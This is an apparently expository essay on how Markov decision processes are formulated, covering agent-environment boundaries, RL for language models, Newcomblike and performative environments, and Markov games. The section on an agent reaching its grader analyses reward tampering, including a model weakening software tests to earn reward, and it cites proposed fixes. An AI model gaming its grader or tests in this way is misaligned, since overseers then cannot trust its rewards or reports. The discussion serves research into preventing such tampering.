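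We may learn little about a machine from knowing one good policy for it. "Service when worn" is optimal if a service succeeds with any probability above 1/4, so we can't infer from its optimality whether services always work or fail two times in three. Two machines with different T can therefore have the same best policy. Similarly, the original and irreparable machines share a chain but have different best policies.

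Under the theorem, the policy and the model remain distinct even for a very general agent. Richens and colleagues call learning such an agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, but they note that their result does not show that the agent uses one, for example to plan. Recovering T from the policy also requires knowing the goals and that the agent is competent at them. The theorem defines competence by comparison with the best possible policy in the same environment, so it already treats the environment and the policy as separate.

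The model and the policy can also change separately. Suppose the workshop loses its best mechanic, and services now succeed only one time in five. This changes T and makes "keep running" the best policy. An agent trained before the mechanic left would keep its old policy until someone retrained it, and anyone who extracted T from that policy would get the old success rate.

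## Where the line between agent and environment is drawn

The definition of an MDP does not fix the line between agent and environment. Whoever writes one down has to choose what to describe with S, A, T and R and what to leave to the policy. Losing the mechanic changed T because the mechanic counted as part of the environment. If the agent were the whole workshop, the same loss would be a change in the agent.

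### The owner and the repair crew

Suppose the machine belongs to an owner who employs a repair crew. Whenever the machine is worn, the crew services it with probability 1/2 and otherwise lets it run. The crew has two actions in the worn state, and its habit is the policy "coin flip". The owner gives no orders. With the line drawn around the owner alone, each state has a single action, "carry on", and the crew's habit becomes part of T and R:

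| Present state | Mean reward for carrying on | Probability that it is good next | Probability that it is worn next |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| worn | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These are the numbers of the "coin flip" chain, so the values are again 37.5 and 25. The owner has only one possible policy, so 37.5 is now the best attainable value from a good machine. For the crew, the best value is 40.

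The line can also fall between these two positions. If the owner decides whether to call the crew, and the crew answers half of all calls, the worn state has the actions "run" and "call". Starting from a good machine, always calling is worth 37.5 and never calling is worth 30. "Always call" is a deterministic policy, but it produces the same states and rewards as the crew's coin flip because the randomness has moved from π into T.

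Where to draw the line depends on what the person using the model can change. An owner who wants to know what the factory is worth under its present crew can use the table above. An owner who could instruct the crew needs the original model, which has separate entries for running and servicing.

### Control as the test

Sutton and Barto's rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. If an owner cannot give the crew orders, then the crew is part of the owner's environment.

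For a robot, the rule draws the line inside the body. The control program can choose the voltage it sends to a motor, but how far the arm moves also depends on the load and on friction in the joints. The voltage is an action, while the motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment. If the motors counted as part of the agent, the possible policies would include some in which a weak motor lifts any load, and a search for the best policy could return one that the robot cannot carry out.

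What an agent knows does not affect where the line is drawn. An agent can know the transition function T completely, and T is still part of the environment. Sutton and Barto point out that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

The reward is a harder case, because a robot may compute it on the same chip as its policy. Sutton and Barto still place the computation outside the agent, arguing that the reward defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The rule describes an existing limit on the agent's control of the motor, but for the reward it is a requirement that the designer has to enforce. An operator who could enter any number in the accounts would get the highest return by entering large numbers, whatever happened to the machine.

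The rule is also slightly circular, because asking what the agent can change requires some idea of what the agent is. In one exercise, Sutton and Barto ask where to draw the line for a driver, whose actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres, or choices of destination. Under a strict reading of the rule, the actions would be muscle twitches, but destinations would be more useful for planning a journey. Sutton and Barto accept that different purposes call for different lines. In a complicated robot, one agent's high-level decisions can be part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

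### Values that move with the line

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, asked which quantities depend on this choice. His main example is a program that learns a video game from screen images, which programmers usually shrink before the neural network receives them. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the state is the small image, or as part of the agent, so that the state is the full image. The program behaves identically under both descriptions, but the optimal action values Q* generally differ, because the full image may contain details that the small one lacks.

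In his smallest example, two screens are equally likely, and the only action earns 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The program cannot tell the screens apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If this limitation is treated as part of the agent, the true action values are 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong on both screens. If it is treated as part of the environment, there is one state with a random reward, and the prediction is exactly right. The program earns 0.5 on average under either description because it has only one action, but a standard type of theorem guarantees at least 0.5 under the second description and only −0.5 under the first.

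Data may not be enough to determine which description is true. Jiang proves that if there are so many screens that none appears twice, no finite record is enough to tell whether each reward was decided by a coin toss or fixed by its screen.

By his account, V^π, Q^π, V*, Q* and the optimal policy all depend on where the line is drawn, but the expected return of a given way of behaving, from a given start distribution, does not. One can estimate that return by running the program many times and averaging, without deciding which parts of the program are the agent. Likewise, the factory earns 37.5 on average wherever the line is drawn, but the optimum is 40 for the crew and 37.5 for the owner.

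At the extreme, one can draw all the random numbers before the process starts and put them into the state. Every transition is then deterministic. Jiang calls this "boundary 0", and a computer game comes close to it, because its random number generator follows a fixed rule. For the machine, imagine a hidden list that fixes, for each future step, whether a good machine would wear out on it. An operator who could read the list would sometimes delay a service. Suppose the machine is worn, and the list shows wear on the next step but not on the one after:

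| Actions | Rewards | Return over three steps | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| service, run, service | −2, 10, −2 | 4.72 | good |
| run, service, run | 2, −2, 10 | 6.80 | good |

Averaged over all lists, the best values rise from 40 and 30 to about 40.3 and 30.6. A real operator cannot reach these values because they depend on reading the list. This is why people do not simply use algorithms designed for deterministic problems, even though every problem has a deterministic description. Such an algorithm would try to learn the values of an agent that knows every chance event in advance.

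A similar mismatch can ruin learning from an expert. Jiang describes a task that ends in one of two situations, each of which requires a different final move. An expert who sees which situation has arisen always makes the right move, so it has no reason to prefer either one. A learner who cannot tell them apart should use its earlier moves to make one situation as likely as possible, then make the final move that situation requires. The expert's earlier moves may be arbitrary, so the learner gains nothing by copying them.

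Q* is defined only once S is fixed, so it may change when S does. But a guarantee about how well a program performs should not get worse because someone redescribed the program without altering it. For fitted Q-iteration, Jiang gives an alternative analysis whose assumptions refer only to averages over data and whose guarantee is the same wherever the line between agent and environment is drawn. He would still keep the usual analyses, which make stronger assumptions but are easier to work with.

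### Whether there is an agent at all

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from where an agent's boundary lies to whether a system is an agent at all. They start from an account in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer must make first.

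On where the boundary lies, they cite Jiang and Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal description. Goals are too easy to attribute, since even a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, so it makes all three policies for the machine optimal. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. "Service when worn" responds to the state of the machine, but it is a fixed rule that the operator never revises.

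Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They do not formally define a frame or offer a proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the choices arbitrary, but the examples show only that several frames are possible, and some may be much better than others. Treating the rock as goal-directed adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity, whereas treating the crew as an agent helps an owner who is considering a bonus for prompt service. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. Much of the frame is also explicit in an MDP. The states and actions fix the boundary, and R fixes the goal, so nobody has to infer the goal from behaviour.

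### One token, one reply or one tool call

For a language model, we must decide where the agent ends and how much text counts as one action. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the familiar version, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition function T adds that token to the text with probability 1. The reward is typically 0 until the text ends, when a grader scores it. All the randomness is in the policy, except for the draw of the prompt and any in the grader.

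If the action is a whole reply, the state is the prompt, and the episode ends after one step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes traditional preference-based training this way. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. The set of actions becomes enormous, since a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 40 billion two-token replies.

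The two versions give every policy the same expected return if γ = 1, which Yang and colleagues describe as the common choice. With a smaller γ, the returns differ. At γ = 0.999 per token, a correct reply of 1,000 tokens has a return of about 0.37 when each token is a step, but 1 when the whole reply is a single step. Even a γ this close to 1 can therefore strongly favor short answers when each token is a step.

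A language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, needs more than one step even if each reply is a single action. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an action is a reply that calls a tool, and the state is the prompt plus all earlier calls and their outputs. The next state adds the new call and its output. This update is deterministic given the output, but the output may be random. For example, a search engine may return different pages for the same query tomorrow, whereas a calculator always returns the same product for the same numbers. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that the environment has no randomness.

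| | One token | One reply | One tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and text so far | Prompt | Prompt, earlier calls and their outputs |
| Transition | Adds the token | Ends the episode | Runs the tool, then adds the call and its output |
| Reward | Usually 0 until the end, then a score | Score of the reply | Score at the end, sometimes also for single calls |
| Chance, apart from the prompt and the grader | Policy | Policy | Policy and tool |

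The recorded text may also leave out part of the tool's condition, because a command can alter files that never appear in the conversation. *AgentRL* (2025) therefore defines the state as the environment's own state together with the text. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats the text the language model receives as the visible part of a larger state, which makes the problem a POMDP.

The size of an action can affect learning even when the possible conversations are the same. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that when an agent uses tools and each action is one token, most transitions add only that token, but the one that completes a tool call also adds a block of the tool's output. They argue that this makes it harder for the critic, a network trained to predict the return, to estimate values. They got better results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing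 puzzle, when they treated each turn as a single action.

A language model can also be part of the environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes a setup in which language models supply T and R as well as the policy. If one language model plays a customer and another plays the sales assistant that an engineer is training, the customer's sampling temperature is part of T, and the assistant's is part of π.

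### Who decides what the language model reads

A harness is a program that runs the tools and assembles the next input between calls to a language model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a paper on the company MiniMax's family of language models, treats the harness, tools and memory as part of the environment. Only text generation belongs to the policy. Each action is one completion, which may contain reasoning, a tool call, a request to edit the context or a message to another agent. The environment then builds the next state, and it may shorten or completely rewrite the text instead of adding to it, as *Agent-R1* (2025) also allows.

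This line simplifies training. Each pair of context and completion is one training example, and the training program does not need information about how the context was produced, so it can work even with harnesses whose internals are inaccessible. But the context alone may not be a complete state. If a harness stores notes outside the context, those notes can differ between two identical contexts, and the same completion can lead to different results. MiniMax also rewards speed, measured by clock time against a reference. The time already used affects that reward, so it belongs in the state too, although the language model may never receive it as input.

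Sutton and Barto's rule supports this line as long as the language model can only request changes to the harness, the program around it. But MiniMax reports that its M2.7 model edits its own harness. Such an edit is still an action that affects the environment, but the harness's code now has to be part of the state because it influences the results of later actions.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) changes the environment to reduce the computation that long reasoning requires. In the usual one-token version, the state grows with every token. The computation in standard language models grows with the square of the text's length, so four times as much reasoning needs about sixteen times as much computation. The paper's environment, Delethink, divides the reasoning into chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, it deletes everything except the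 question, roughly the last 4,000 tokens and, in practice, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning. Transitions are still deterministic, but the state can no longer grow without limit, so the language model has to write down anything it will need later near the end of each chunk.

Aghajohari and colleagues used Delethink to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for up to 24,000 tokens, in one full chunk followed by four that each added 4,000 new tokens. It matched or beat the same model trained in the usual environment with the same limit. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, they estimate that training on one H100 processor would take 7 months with Delethink and 27 months in the usual environment. Below 32,000 tokens, Delethink can be slower because other parts of the computation dominate and it has to process the retained text again.

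Deleting text can also remove useful information. Aghajohari and colleagues tested this with crosswords, where a solver needs the words it has already found. Existing language models remained competitive without special training, but the method's limits were visible. In mathematics, chunks of 2,000 tokens gave lower accuracy than chunks of 8,000 for the same total amount of reasoning.

One could describe the same system with the deletion inside the agent. The environment would keep the full text, and the policy would ignore most of it. The probability of each trajectory would not change, as in Jiang's example of the shrunken image. But the best attainable value could be higher, because the set of policies would include some that use the full text.

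Reasoning can be placed on either side of the line between agent and environment. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, give the agent a "thought state" alongside the environment's state, and thought actions that change only the thought state and give no reward. They prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action if rewards are never negative and some positive reward is always reachable. This is because thinking delays the reward, and the agent could immediately act as it would after thinking. Thinking can still help during learning. If the current policy is worth 5 in one thought state and 8 in another, then with γ = 0.9 a single thought action that leads from the first to the second raises the value from 5 to 7.2. Acting immediately as in the second thought state would be worth 8, but the agent may not have learned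 to do that yet. A language model may never be able to, because it can do only a limited amount of computation per token.

### Is the usual formulation degenerate?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that the one-token version is an MDP in little more than form. They object to the assumptions that the state is merely a list of the agent's own past actions and that the final reward is divided evenly among all the tokens. In their view, these assumptions together reduce the problem to a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward. The choice is the entire answer, and writing it token by token is only a way of assembling it.

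They then simplify GRPO's formula, leaving out clipping and the penalty for moving away from the original language model. The result resembles a simpler method: sample answers, sort them into right and wrong, and make the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less so. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two methods performed about equally well:

| Language model | GRPO | Sorting method |
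|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84.6 | 83.5 |

The even division also helps explain why answers get longer during training. Longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. If a wrong answer has a score of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

The argument is right that nothing unexpected happens while the language model writes in the one-token version, so the model could choose all its tokens in advance and lose nothing. In that case, Bellman's list of decisions is as good as a rule. When the model calls tools, a fixed list no longer works, because the best second call may depend on what the first one returned. Li and colleagues therefore accept the bandit description for single replies but use an MDP for conversations with several turns.

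The word "degenerate" is still too strong. Any MDP can use its full history as the state, so building the state from past actions is not a flaw in itself. The intermediate states also have different values. Suppose a language model chooses equally often between two methods in its first line, one that succeeds with probability 0.9 and one that succeeds with probability 0.3. Its overall chance of solving the problem is 0.6, but an algorithm that estimated the value after each line could reward the choice of method separately. GRPO does not do this. The second assumption is therefore part of the training method, since S, A, T and R do not specify how an algorithm distributes credit. Yang and colleagues note that most current methods rely on complete returns even though alternatives exist.

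The two methods also weight answers differently. If a quarter of the sampled answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, while the sorting method weights them equally. The results sometimes differ too. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 34.0 per cent on MATH-500 with GRPO and 49.4 per cent with the sorting method. Samineni and colleagues call the second result "slightly higher", but a 15-point gap is hard to reconcile with the methods being equivalent.

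### When the agent can reach the grader

So far the grader has stayed the same whatever the agent did. Even a grader that makes random errors has fixed error rates. If an action can change how the grader works, the grader's condition affects later rewards and therefore belongs in the state.

Suppose a meter records what the machine earns, and the operator's reward is the meter's reading. The operator can rig the meter, which takes one step, earns nothing and leaves the machine as it was. From then on the meter records 10 for every run, even when a worn machine really earns 2. It still records −2 for a service. If the state were only "good" or "worn", running a worn machine would bring a reward of 2 before the rigging and 10 afterwards, and the Markov property would fail. With the meter's condition included, there are four states, and R is well defined again:

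| Policy, starting from good with an honest meter | Recorded value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 30 | 30 |
| Service when worn | 40 | 40 |
| Run until worn, rig the meter, then keep running | 45 | 29 |

The last policy is optimal for this MDP because it maximizes the recorded reward, which is what R describes, but the factory actually earns less than if the operator had kept running. The mistake is treating the recorded reward as the intended one, which was safe only while the meter was out of the operator's reach. The design violates Sutton and Barto's requirement that the agent be unable to change the reward computation.

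The same applies to language models that write software. To grade a bug fix, MiniMax runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. If a language model could edit those tests, their contents would be part of the state, and weakening a test could earn the same reward as fixing the program.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem theoretically in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They propose, among other solutions, that the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, even futures in which that function has changed. For a worn machine with an unrigged meter, this rule gives rigging a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the machine would really earn 2 on every later step. A service is worth 30, so the operator leaves the meter alone.

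The proposal requires an agent that can predict how the current reward function would score those futures. It also does not cover tampering with the function's inputs, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem. If the operator leaves the meter unaltered but feeds it false sensor readings, the current reward function gives a high score to a machine that is still worn.

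## Environments that respond to the policy itself

Rigging the meter is an action, so the state could record its effect. But some environments respond to the policy before the agent has acted on it. For example, a repair contractor might charge more per service to a customer known for ordering service at the first sign of wear.

An MDP rules this out. Whenever two policies π and π′ can both take action a in state s, we must have

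Pr^π(s_{t+1} = s′ | s_t = s, a_t = a) = Pr^π′(s_{t+1} = s′ | s_t = s, a_t = a) = T(s′|s,a),

where the superscript is the policy the agent follows. The same must hold for the reward. T and R may depend on the action taken, but not on the probabilities with which the policy would have chosen other actions, in this state or any other. A service that the operator orders after a coin toss must cost as much, and work as well, as one the operator was certain to order.

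This assumption is separate from the Markov property. If the contractor sets a constant charge for each customer, the past doesn't help predict the next reward under any single policy, but R still differs between policies.

### A predictor and two boxes

An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds 1,000. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who knows p puts 1,000,000 in the closed box with probability p and otherwise leaves it empty. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

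| p | Average payoff for the closed box alone | Average payoff for both boxes | Expected payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last column is p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p)(1,000,000p + 1,000), which simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). It is highest at p = 1, although at any fixed p, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one.

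No transition function can describe this dependence on the policy. If the next state records whether the closed box was full, T(full|start, closed box) would have to be 0.5 for one policy and 1 for another. We could treat the contents as a hidden first state, but then the start distribution μ would depend on the policy.

A fixed reward of 1,000,000 for the closed box and 1,000 for both would reproduce the last column of the table, but not the two columns before it. Those rewards describe a different predictor, one who foresees the action itself, including the result of any coin toss used to choose it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that if the agent can't randomize unpredictably, an ordinary MDP can describe a predictor who foresees the action with fixed accuracy. With 99 per cent accuracy, the closed box alone pays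 990,000 on average and both boxes pay 11,000, whatever the policy.

A predictor that knows the policy is easy to build when the agent is a program, because the environment can run a copy of the agent. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose testing agents in a set of such environments. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on its own behaviour to do well across many of them.

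Methods that rely on T cancelling out give wrong answers here. From data collected at p = 0.5, importance sampling would estimate 500,000 for always taking the closed box and 501,000 for always taking both. The true values are 1,000,000 and 1,000. The usual policy gradient is the difference between the two average payoffs, −1,000, so following it would lower p. The true slope is 999,000, because raising p also raises the expected contents of the closed box.

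### Where value-based learners can settle

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which T and R take the policy as an additional input. They study learners that estimate action values from experience and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate, as Q-learning does. Their main condition is ratifiability. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest action value when the agent follows π.

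They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. Otherwise the learner would eventually estimate that some other action was better and change its policy. In the box problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner cannot converge to the best policy. If it converges at all, it ends up with 1,000.

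The result depends on continued exploration. A learner that stops taking both boxes early could settle on the closed box, because it no longer learns about the extra 1,000. Bell and colleagues prove that a weaker condition holds in this case: only the actions the policy still takes must have equal values. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so it does little to separate good policies from bad ones.

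If T and R change continuously with the policy, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may never reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller does, and the traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. If the traveller chooses Damascus with probability x, the expected reward is 20x(1 − x). This reaches its maximum of 5 at x = 1/2, which is also the only ratifiable policy.

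A learner that takes the action it rates highest, except for rare experiments, cannot settle on tossing a coin. That action keeps changing, but at any moment the learner's policy is almost deterministic, so Death is almost always in the city it chooses. As the experiments become rarer, the average reward approaches 0. Even if the learner spends half its time in each city, it does much worse than a traveller who tosses a coin every time.

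Learners that shift more gradually between actions can do better. In a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, Bell and colleagues found that a learner reliably reached this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they constructed a three-action problem in which this kind of learner almost surely never converges.

### Populations that adapt

The same difficulty can arise without a predictor. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so careful driving may do better in the experiment. Once many cars always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and the measured advantage shrinks.

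*Performative Prediction* (2020) studied predictions that change what they predict. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) extended the idea to MDPs in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, where deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own transitions and rewards. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy in the environment it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more after the environment had responded to that other policy.

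Suppose the contractor charges 2 + 8p per service, where p is the probability that the operator services a worn machine. Starting from worn:

| Policy | Charge per service | Value | Value of always servicing if the charge stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Coin flip | 6 | 20 | 23.3 |
| Service when worn | 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

"Coin flip" is performatively optimal among stationary policies, but it isn't stable. At a charge of 6, the operator seems to gain by always servicing, but after the switch the charge rises to 10 and the value falls to 16.7. "Service when worn" is stable because it still beats "keep running" at a charge of 10.

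Engineers often respond to a changing environment by retraining, which means finding the best policy for the current environment, deploying it and repeating. With this contractor, retraining stops at "service when worn". If the charge were 2 + 16p, retraining would never stop. At a charge of 2, servicing is better, but adopting it raises the charge to 18. Running is then better, and switching to it lowers the charge to 2 again. The only stable policy would service with probability 3/4, at a charge of 14, and would be worth no more than never servicing.

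To guarantee convergence, Mandal and colleagues limit how strongly the environment can respond. The changes in rewards and transitions may be at most ε_r and ε_p times the change in discounted visits. They also subtract a penalty from the return, λ/2 times the sum of the squared discounted visits, which discourages abrupt changes of policy. With S states, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalized problem if

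λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

This condition is demanding. With two states, γ = 0.8, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transitions, λ must exceed 424. The penalties for "keep running" and "service when worn" would then differ by more than 1,000. If rewards were at most 1, no return could exceed 5, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the policy.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and retraining in the experiments converged with far less than it requires. One agent moved across a grid while others could override its moves, and it retrained after each of their responses. With λ = 1, retraining did not converge when the others reacted very sharply to small differences in value. When they reacted less sharply, it converged once λ was large enough.

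Later work relaxed several of these restrictions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extended the convergence results to problems with many states, provided the transitions and rewards have a linear structure. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy, since users rarely change their habits immediately. Their method combines data from several deployments and converged faster than ordinary retraining in their experiments.

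These methods look for stable policies, which can be worse than optimal ones. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate the slope of the return by comparing nearby policies, each in the environment it produces. They prove convergence in polynomial time to a policy that is optimal for the return plus an entropy bonus. Their proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, that every state be visited enough, and that the bonus be large enough to outweigh the environment's response.

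*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the missing terms to the policy gradient, one for the policy's effect on rewards and one for its effect on transitions. In the box problem, the reward term is 1,000,000, which corrects the slope from −1,000 to 999,000. The agent can calculate these terms only if it knows or can estimate how the environment responds. The guarantee is also loose, since for the paper's main class of problems it allows an error of about 1 / (1 − γ), the total discounted value of an extra reward of 1 at every step.

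Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies environments that can respond to a policy in any way, even abruptly. The learner may draw a policy at random before each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule always approaches local stability, where, to a first approximation, small changes to the policies bring no gain. Global stability, where no change of any size brings a gain, can be impossible.

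In a small case of Mandal's example, an agent must pass two stages, choosing one of two doors at each. The same door is safe at both stages, and the environment sets it to be whichever door gives the agent's policy the lower chance of survival. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each stage survives with probability 1/4. By randomly biasing the coin very slightly toward one door or the other, it can make each door safe half the time. If the environment doesn't respond to the change, always choosing the first door at only one stage still gives an average survival probability of 1/4, but choosing it at both stages gives 1/2.

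Mixing policies does not avoid this. The agent's deployed policy survives with probability at most 1/4, while one of the two fixed doors is safe at least half the time. Mandal shows that if transitions stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed T, another learning rule can reduce the gap from global stability to a limit proportional to ε_P. With the contractor, only the rewards respond to the policy, so ε_P is 0 and the gap can shrink to zero.

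### Opponents who learn

Another agent with a fixed policy σ can be part of the environment, like the crew that serviced the machine half the time. If b is its action, we average over its choices:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ_b σ(b|s) T(s′|s,a,b).

If the other agent changes σ as it learns, this average changes too, and there is no longer a single T.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best policy is always paper, which earns 1 per round. An opponent who learns will switch to scissors, and the same policy then earns −1. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x, y and z. Its expected payoffs are

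- y − z against rock,
- z − x against paper,
- x − y against scissors.

These add up to 0, so the lowest can't be above 0, and it equals 0 only if x = y = z = 1/3. An agent that plays each move with probability 1/3 can't lose on average, even to an opponent who knows its policy. The drawback is that it also averages 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, whom it could beat every time by playing paper.

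Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought a suitable model from game theory to reinforcement learning. A Markov game is Shapley's stochastic game under another name. Each player has its own reward function, and because T(s′|s,a,b) includes everyone's actions, it stays fixed even while the players learn. With two players whose interests are exactly opposed, the value of a state is

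V(s) = max over π of min over b of Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a,b),

where Q(s,a,b) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent chooses the probabilities that give the best result against the worst opposing move.

Littman tested this on a small soccer game, comparing ordinary Q-learning with minimax-Q, which learns the values in this equation. After a million steps of training, Littman froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The table shows the percentage of games each policy won:

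| Training | Against random play | Against a hand-written player | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, against another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Minimax-Q, against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, against another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |

The 76.3 per cent was partly luck, because that policy happened to have a perfect defence against the hand-written player. Its challenger found a perfect defence against its attack, which is possible against any deterministic attack in this game. The minimax-Q policies had not fully converged, because otherwise they should have broken even with their challengers.

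In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman discusses an objection to freezing the policies. An agent that keeps learning might not need to randomize, since it could change its play whenever an opponent began to exploit it. Littman accepts that continual learning is sometimes appropriate but still thinks it's reasonable to want a good policy that no longer learns. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that adapts deterministically is safe only as long as its opponent can't predict the next change.

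### Repairs and their costs

Adding p to the state of the box problem makes R a fixed function again, but taking both boxes still earns the agent 1,000 more in every state. The reformulation works only if the agent chooses p as its action. The problem then has one state, an action for every p between 0 and 1, and a reward of 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so the best action is p = 1.

The drawback is that a whole policy now counts as one action. With 100 states, two actions in each and eleven possible probabilities per state, there are 11^100 policies. The agent can no longer improve its decisions one state at a time, or use the data from one policy to evaluate another without further assumptions. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict the return as a function of the policy, which would avoid the problem in principle, but they leave open how practical this is.

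When the others respond only to past behaviour, it is easier to put their memory into the state. Suppose the contractor charges 10 if the operator's last decision about a worn machine was to service it, and 2 if it was to run it. Adding that decision to the state gives an ordinary MDP with four states. The best policy is again to run a newly worn machine once before each service, which keeps the charge at 2. A newly worn machine is then worth 24.1, as before, compared with 16.7 if the operator always services at once.

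This repair restores the Bellman equation and a deterministic optimal policy. But if the charge depended on the last ten decisions, there would be 2,048 states, and if the operator couldn't see the contractor's records, the problem would be partially observable. The repair also doesn't work for a predictor who runs a copy of the agent, because the prediction doesn't depend on anything the agent has already done.

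Another approach is to use a longer time scale, treating each deployment as one step and measuring the return only after the environment settles. For self-driving cars, this would mean using the same driving style in all of them across a whole city until other drivers get used to it. Comparing policies this way takes the other drivers' response into account, and can find an optimal policy where retraining would find only a stable one. Rank and colleagues give conditions under which an environment settles if the policy stays the same.

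Waiting uses up time and data. If half the remaining adjustment happens each month, about 6 per cent is left after four months. An operator who tried eleven values of p for four months each would need almost four years, and the contractor might change its prices for other reasons in the meantime.

A game model keeps T fixed by making the other agents' choices explicit, but the modeler must specify which actions they can take and how they choose among them. Bell and colleagues doubt that people respond to self-driving cars by maximizing expected utility, especially when a crash is unlikely but serious. Minimax avoids having to predict the opponent by assuming the worst, but it gives up reward against weak or friendly opponents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a related idea to one-state problems, including Newcomblike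 ones, by choosing the policy whose lowest expected return over a set of possible environments is highest.

When interests are not exactly opposed, players may look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that agents that learn about each other in a particular way eventually come arbitrarily close to one. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) study games in which the environment also responds to all the players' policies. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, they show that a stable equilibrium still exists if this response is limited. An equilibrium need not be good for any player, and Littman doubts that games with partly shared interests have a meaningful general solution.

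### Agents computed by their world

So far, the environment has responded to the policy, but the policy has remained outside the environment. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau objects that any real program is part of the world and that the world computes it. Orseau and Ring formalize this idea in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They first let the agent and the environment share memory, then let the environment perform all of the agent's computations.

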